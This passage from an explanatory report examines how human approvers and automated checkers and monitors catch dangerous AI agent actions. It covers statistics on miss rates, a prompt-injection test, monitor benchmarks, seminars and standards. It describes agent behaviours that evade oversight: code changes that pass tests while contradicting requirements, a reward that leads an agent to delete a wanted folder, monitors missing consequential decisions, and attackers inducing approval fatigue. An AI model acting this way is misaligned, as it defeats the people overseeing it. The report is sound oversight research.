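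Small samples cause trouble here as well, because they can produce rates of 0 or 1, and $z(0)$ and $z(1)$ are infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. In the last of the Microsoft studies, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and rejected two of 24 right answers with the old display and none with the new one. The corrected $d'$ rises from 1.4 to 2.2, but the whole increase comes from those two rejected answers.

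### Planting dangers

Airports have long tested baggage screeners on the job. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds stored pictures of weapons and bombs to the X-ray images of real bags. The software records whether the screener spots them and shows the screener the result. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback.

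People also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate quadrupled when researchers cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial screening task. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Compared with these rates, the 86% in Anthropic's trial is unsurprising.

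Planted threats make targets more common, so they may improve the performance they are supposed to measure. An airport that stops planting threats because its results are good can't assume that its screeners will stay as good. But the improvement is hard to obtain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the tendency to miss rare targets "particularly stubborn", and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, but false alarms also rose.

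Planting dangerous actions among an AI agent's requests for approval is the most direct way to measure how many a human reviewer misses, because the evaluator knows which actions are dangerous. The main weakness is that planted dangers may be easier to spot than real ones. Evaluators should also include unusual but harmless requests, or they can't tell a careful reviewer from one who refuses anything unfamiliar.

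The number of planted dangers also affects what a test can measure. Anthropic used one per tester, so the result for the whole group is fairly precise (a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%), and no tester could learn to expect more. But one danger is far too few to estimate a particular person's hit rate. Even if a company plants 20 over several months and its administrator catches 18, the administrator's true hit rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

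### Changing one condition at a time

A checker can judge the same actions again under new conditions, as in Yang and colleagues' tests with and without stated rules. Because the actions stay the same, a change in the error rate can't come from the agent behaving differently.

Comparing two conditions on the same actions allows a more powerful statistical test, which uses only the actions on which the conditions disagree. Anthropic's trial has this structure. Auto mode and the testers disagreed about 806 commands, and auto mode was right on 800 of them. If the two were equally good, each should have been right on about half.

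Replaying recorded actions can't show how the agent would respond. In real use, better instructions might lead it to propose different actions, and a block might lead it to try another route. Yang and colleagues therefore also reran the complete tasks. They did not test attackers who adapt to the checker's answers, and a fixed set of recorded actions can't represent such attackers.

Because people remember tasks they have seen, researchers comparing interfaces usually give each person different tasks with each display and vary the order. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this in their final study. They wrote the new display's annotations by hand, so the result shows how such a display might perform if a program could write annotations equally well. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays.

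Twelve participants are enough to reveal how a display confuses its users, but far too few to measure a small gain in accuracy. The study collected 48 judgements per display, and it would have needed roughly 1,700 per display to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference in accuracy it observed (73% against 77%).

### Records of real use

Production logs record what people do outside of tests, and are the source of the finding that users approve 97% of prompts. But they don't record which decisions were right. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, the software company, and calls this evidence that the checker is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure alone can't support that claim, because a checker that blocked harmless actions at random could produce the same figure.

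Someone has to grade the logged actions. Anthropic's audit was biased because it covered only flagged sessions. Grading a random sample of all sessions, with people checking some of the grades, would avoid this bias. Users had also chosen their own mode, which introduced a second bias that randomly assigning teams to modes would remove.

Field studies lasting months would be needed to see whether overseers lose skill, grow careless or learn to work around the process. A company could run one with little new infrastructure by having some teams approve every risky action and others approve only irreversible ones. It would plant a few dangerous actions each month and compare the teams' results over a year. The agents would change during that year, so differences between teams would be more informative than trends within each team.

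### Simulated overseers

Simulations need few resources and can cover thousands of runs, including dangerous ones. They are useful for testing whether a method could help under stated assumptions. But they often assume what an evaluation should measure. For instance, Overman and Bayati's simulated person almost never failed to oversee a risky step.

Simulated and real people can also run into different problems. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the Collaborative Gym benchmark, in which agents performed better when working with a person, real or simulated. Communication problems made tasks take more steps with simulated users and occurred in 65% of cases with real users. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies language models as overseers and how a record of the agent's procedure shifts their decision criterion. This is directly relevant to automated checkers, but it is not a sound basis for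 predicting what a company's administrators will do.

### When nothing goes wrong

The most serious failures are rare, so a test may well produce none. Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

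In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attempts succeeded, which would give an upper bound of about 0.4%. But these were 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. If a model always reacts to a given scenario in the same way, the repeats add nothing, and the bound is $3/72$, or about 4%. The truth is probably in between. With $k$ attempts per scenario and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective number of trials is

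$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 would leave 131 effective trials and a bound of about 2.3%. More scenarios would help much more than more repeats.

The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. The testers optimised their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models they reported on. That made the comparison between models fairer, but an attacker who tunes an attack to the model in use might succeed more often.

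Trials without failures can't by themselves establish the safety that long runs require. For a 1,000-step run to have a 99% chance of causing no harm, the risk per step must be about one in 100,000. Demonstrating a risk that low would take some 300,000 independent trials without a failure. Evaluators can learn more from fewer trials by counting attempted as well as completed dangerous actions, as Saunders and colleagues did with the forbidden zone in Pong.

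### Can monitors find the decisions a user should see?

People can't judge a decision that nobody shows them. AgentMonBench, which Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, released in October, tests whether a language model acting as a *monitor* can find consequential choices in an agent's work and point the user to the evidence. It covers software engineering and has three parts, each with 100 examples:

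- **SpecGAP.** The researchers deleted several conditions from a task's written requirements but left the code that implements them. The monitor has to find behaviour that the requirements no longer cover. For example, a missing rule on how to score unanswered questions could reverse a ranking of models.
- **SilentSwap.** They made five changes to the code that contradict the requirements but pass all the existing tests, such as accepting answers with a similar meaning when the requirements call for an exact match.
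- **FeedbackTrace.** They took real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done, and cut each one off just before the objection. The monitor has to identify the decision in question. In one example, the agent's clean-up would have deleted data that the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, with and without a method that organises the record into a graph of linked behaviours and evidence. On FeedbackTrace, two other language models scored how well each answer matched the decision the user had objected to. GLM-5.3 with the graph scored highest, at 0.52 out of 1, while the best score without the graph was 0.51, from GPT-5.6 Terra.

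Those tests always contained something to find. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 50 sessions that warranted notifying the user with 50 that did not. The values of $d'$ below are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates.

| Monitor | Raw record: hits / false alarms | $d'$ | With the graph: hits / false alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% / 88% | 0.1 | 94% / 84% | 0.6 |
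| Kimi K3 | 50% / 40% | 0.3 | 58% / 30% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% / 36% | 0.3 | 54% / 16% | 1.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the cases it should have flagged, but it flagged nearly everything and was the worst of the three models at distinguishing those cases from the rest. Each $d'$, the measure of this ability, is uncertain by half a point or more, but the graph helped all three models.

In every FeedbackTrace failure that the researchers analysed, the monitor had the relevant evidence but misjudged it. Longer sessions were also harder for the three models working from the raw record. The share of their answers that cited the right evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

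FeedbackTrace relies on users' objections to identify the decisions that matter, so it leaves out every decision that users failed to notice, which may be the most important ones for oversight. The evaluation also ends with the monitor's report, so it does not measure whether people who read such reports make better decisions.

### Does the person add anything?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI systems alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). That would put the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results.

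Human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. They did worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger than people, and better than either alone where people were stronger. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise it as teams doing worse than either alone.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a version of their analysis that covers only generative AI and is kept up to date by AI agents. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that the October run included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found the same pattern. On average, people working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons because few studies measured the AI alone.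 Results also varied widely between experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the analysis can't show that this was the cause.

These experiments mostly measured the quality of finished work, so they are indirect evidence about stopping dangerous actions. Approval also differs in that, if either the checker or the person can veto an action, the pair catches at least as many dangers as the better of the two would alone. Whether the person is worth adding then depends on the extra refusals and time.

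Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, the checker misses 11% of them, and the person refuses 5.2% of what it missed, as in Anthropic's trial. The person then stops about 0.11 more dangerous actions. If the person also refuses 3% of the harmless actions, they block about 29, or some 260 for each additional dangerous action stopped. These rates again come from different settings, and a bookkeeper who knows the folders would surely do better. To find out how much better, a company must measure both how many dangerous actions she catches and how many harmless ones she refuses, among those the checker lets through.

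## How researchers and practitioners exchange work on oversight

To measure what a bookkeeper adds to a permission checker, a company needs to know how to write the algorithm that determines when to ask her, how to design the prompt she reads, how her attention fades, and what the law requires of her. The people who study these things mostly work in separate fields, and researchers in each field make assumptions that those in another could correct.

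For instance, the theorems by Plaut and colleagues in effect assume a mentor who never tires, since the proof treats the last answer as no worse than the first. At 30 seconds each, the roughly 100,000 questions in the single-feature example would take 833 hours, or 104 working days, to answer. Anthropic's testers did get worse, refusing fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Gaube and colleagues list poor vigilance during long passive monitoring as a well-known limit on oversight, so a psychologist would probably have questioned the assumption immediately.

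An engineer who sets the threshold for an alert needs a number. But the legal working group at a seminar organised by Langer and colleagues concluded that legal criteria alone can't settle how much oversight is sufficient, because that takes a value judgement.

Exchange between the fields is worth the effort if it leads to shared definitions, comparable data, or changes in how companies oversee their systems.

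### An invited seminar on human oversight

Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, hosts small, invitation-only seminars. Its seminar on human oversight, number 25272, ran from 29 June to 4 July 2025. Langer and colleagues list 29 participants from AI, human-computer interaction, psychology, philosophy and law. All but two gave a university or research institute as their affiliation. The other two came from Microsoft and BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, so probably almost none of the participants oversee AI systems for a living.

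Five opening talks covered the definition of oversight, interface design, the law, older research on automation, and ordinary users who uncover harms that formal audits miss. The talk on automation pointed out that many of the "new" problems are old ones, and a working group later called the subject "old human factors wine in a new bottle". In the legal talk, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained that the AI Act uses a narrow concept of oversight that excludes, for example, re-examining a decision after someone contests it.

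Two working groups on specific uses of AI, driving and hiring, had trouble with the idea of a "safe state". The driving group asked whether a vehicle always has one and whether anyone can always enforce it. The hiring group asked what the term could mean for a system that doesn't work in real time. Pausing a recruitment platform does nothing for the applicants it has already rejected. The hiring group also noted that discrimination may show up only across many decisions, so a person who approves matches one at a time could miss it.

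The participants also wrote plots for imaginary episodes of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong. In one, a border agent's job becomes a formality. New oversight rules are supposed to keep him responsible, but he feels powerless and burns out. In another, a transport official traces chaos on the railways to a productivity tool he had authorised. These plots deal with how oversight affects the overseer, which is easy to leave out of a technical design.

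### What came out of the seminar

The main result was a general framework, which Gaube and colleagues published in 2026. It separates the *task layer* (the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under) from an *oversight layer*, where people monitor the task and intervene. The oversight layer has at least three parts:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs. An administrator refuses to let the agent delete "archive".
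- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns. An engineer reads months of logs, sees that the agent keeps mistaking old folders for leftovers, and changes its instructions.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer finds that nobody with the right authority is approving deletions and has the process changed.

The framework also distinguishes three levels of effectiveness. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. *Error detection* is harder because the person must notice the problem and decide whether to override the system. *Synergy* is harder still because the person must step in when the AI is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, ideally so that the two together do better than either alone.

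These terms help reconcile results that seem to conflict. The people who supervised ThriftyDAgger's robots did well at handovers, Anthropic's testers did badly at error detection, and Vaccaro and colleagues measured synergy. A company can't use good results on handovers as evidence about error detection or synergy.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for recording who oversees what, with which tools and what authority. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two people were officially overseers and that each might leave the job to the other. The researchers tried out the template themselves and didn't measure whether it reduced harm. They also say that real-time oversight, their main subject, may be infeasible for systems made up of many interacting agents.

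Besides this paper, the participants' plans included a classification of oversight scenarios, a paper based on the *Black Mirror* plots, further work on the AI Act, and a software toolkit for testing oversight. The toolkit could be the most valuable, since it might let different research groups measure overseers in the same way.

### Conference workshops

Two workshops in 2026, both called AI CHAOS, continued the seminar's work, though neither was specifically about agents. The first took place on 23 March in Cyprus as part of a conference on intelligent user interfaces. Its call for papers, *CHAOS'26*, invited short papers and posters on topics from interface design to regulation.

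The second was part of CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, in Barcelona in April. *AI CHAOS! 2nd Workshop on the Challenges for Human Oversight of AI* (Khadar, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for about 50 people in groups of five. Each group would design oversight for one example that a participant had submitted. Other groups would then look for ways the design could fail, and the organisers would turn the results into guidelines. Having outsiders look for failures is a good way to find a design's obvious flaws, but it can't show how the design works with a tired administrator. The workshop also had only three hours.

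ICML's *Human-AI Collaboration in Sequential Decision-Making* describes an earlier workshop, held in 2021, on decisions made in sequence. The workshop had three themes: accountability and trust, adapting to each other over a long collaboration, and working together reliably despite a mismatch, such as a difference in what the person and the machine perceive or value. For example, the server agent sees leftovers and the bookkeeper sees invoices.

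ICML lists 15 accepted papers for the workshop. Some were about switching control within a team or keeping shared control safe, and others about cooperation in the card game Hanabi. The workshop had no official proceedings, but the organisers reused some of the material in a tutorial at another conference that year.

ICML's related 2022 *Workshop on Human-Machine Collaboration and Teaming* had both deferral and automation bias on its agenda, so researchers on deferral were hearing about the weaknesses of human overseers by then. But Plaut and colleagues still assumed an unchanging mentor in 2024, and Mou and colleagues' method for experts whose accuracy drifts came out only in 2026. It is hard to tell how much the workshop contributed to that method.

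### Agreeing on what a good explanation is

An overseer often has to rely on the agent's explanation of what it is doing, but researchers disagree about what makes such an explanation good. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, reports on another Dagstuhl seminar, held in September 2024. Participants first met in groups by field and wrote down what they meant by the main terms.

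Even the word "goal" caused difficulty, because some people took it to mean a reward to maximise and others a description of the situations that count as success. On the server, the reward might be for freeing as many gigabytes as possible, while the description might be "the old files are gone and the invoices are still there". An agent that maximises the reward has a reason to delete "archive".

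The fields also proposed different measures of a good explanation. The table gives a few from each.

| Field | Some proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Planning | Whether users understand the explanation, can act on it and feel less uncertain |
| Robotics | Whether it is useful, and whether the user needed one at that moment |
| Reinforcement learning | Whether it is correct and faithful to the algorithm, and whether users perform better |
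| Cognitive science | Whether it is accurate, easy to understand and not too tiring |

Suppose the server agent explains that it chose "archive" because nobody had opened the folder for a year. The explanation could be faithful to the algorithm and still not help the bookkeeper, who needs to know whether another copy exists. One study could therefore count it as a success and another as a failure.

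One working group discussed when a system should explain itself without being asked. It suggested doing so before an action that may be irreversible or whose possible results differ greatly in value. An explanation at that point could still help prevent a loss. The group also suggested explaining after an unexpected outcome, which the system could detect from a large change in its estimate of expected value.

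The group also pointed out that people's questions are often incomplete. "Why are you deleting archive?" could mean "instead of keeping it?" or "instead of the folder next to it?", and each needs a different answer.

Baier and colleagues combined the groups' answers into a first sketch of a shared classification. The most common complaint was that the seminar was too short to work out the details.

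### Shared benchmarks and outside tests

The 2024 seminar also produced a proposal for an "xAI gym", a package of standard environments, agents and evaluation methods that any researcher could add to. It would report several measures instead of one score, because the participants worried that researchers would try to raise a single score instead of learning from it.

Because Ji and colleagues shared AmPermBench, Yang and colleagues could reuse its tasks instead of writing their own, but they also inherited the flaws in its reference answers. If companies start tuning their checkers to these 128 tasks, a better score may no longer mean a safer checker.

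Commissioned tests can also produce comparable data, as when Trajectory Labs tried the same attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. They can affect practice quickly, since a company can cite the results to support a change such as making auto mode the default. But the company paying for a test usually has a say in what it covers. For example, a company that sells a permission checker has little reason to fund a study of how well a rested bookkeeper handles one question a week.

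### The Singapore Consensus

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, after a meeting that Singapore organised in May. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as people from government bodies in Europe and Asia. The companies that build agents therefore had a much larger part in it than in the Dagstuhl seminar on oversight.

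A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, the last of which is human oversight. It starts from the view that people can't approve every action in a long run. They should instead make decisions at set points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The principle divides the work as follows:

- **Developers** should build the interfaces that overseers need and make sure that the agent can pause and ask for input. They should use data on the agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements.
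- **Deployers** should choose a combination of approval, live monitoring, review in batches and AI-assisted oversight that suits their own use.
- **Whoever coordinates several agents** should keep oversight consistent when one agent passes work to another.

A related principle on interrupting agents requires stop controls that the agent can't tamper with. It also makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary. The company could meet that duty on the server only if it had a backup.

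The advice to relax approval as an agent builds a good record is sensible for mistakes that people can fix, but risky for irreversible actions. Suppose the server agent makes ten deletions a day for three weeks without an accident. By the $3/n$ rule, that record of 210 deletions is still consistent with an accident risk of about 1.4% per deletion, or one in 70. The advice doesn't specify how long the record should be.

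Bengio and colleagues describe the main document as a scientific consensus, not a policy, and it isn't binding. Much of the material on oversight records what companies already do. OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required a person to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's tools let a person approve, refuse, or change a proposed action. The companion report also collects warnings about approval fatigue, including one from Google DeepMind researchers that attackers may try to cause it. The document is therefore most useful as a shared checklist. It doesn't cover agents that work exactly as designed and effectively pursue harmful goals.

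### Technical standards

Standards can change practice more, because a company that follows an officially adopted European standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one on human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October.

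The draft addresses many of the problems psychologists have raised. According to DIN, it has sections on overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, how quickly a person must react, and what to do if real-time intervention is technically infeasible. If the final version requires providers to measure automation bias, they would have to collect evidence that is now scarce.

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Approval before each action is not a separate category, although the draft has special provisions to stop biometric identification systems from releasing unreviewed results. Retrospective review would come too late for the server.

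CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* describes a meeting of more than 300 experts from 24 countries, with over 1,000 more on national committees. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* notes that Europe's trade union confederation also takes part in the standards work. This is helpful because many overseers are employees whose workload and authority depend on their employer.

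CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary fast track that lets delayed AI standards skip the formal vote if the public comment stage has a positive outcome. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the faster process could undermine consensus. Under the fast track, the committee deals with comments in the next version of a standard. If the oversight draft takes this route, any flaw a psychologist found this autumn in its test for automation bias would remain in the first edition.
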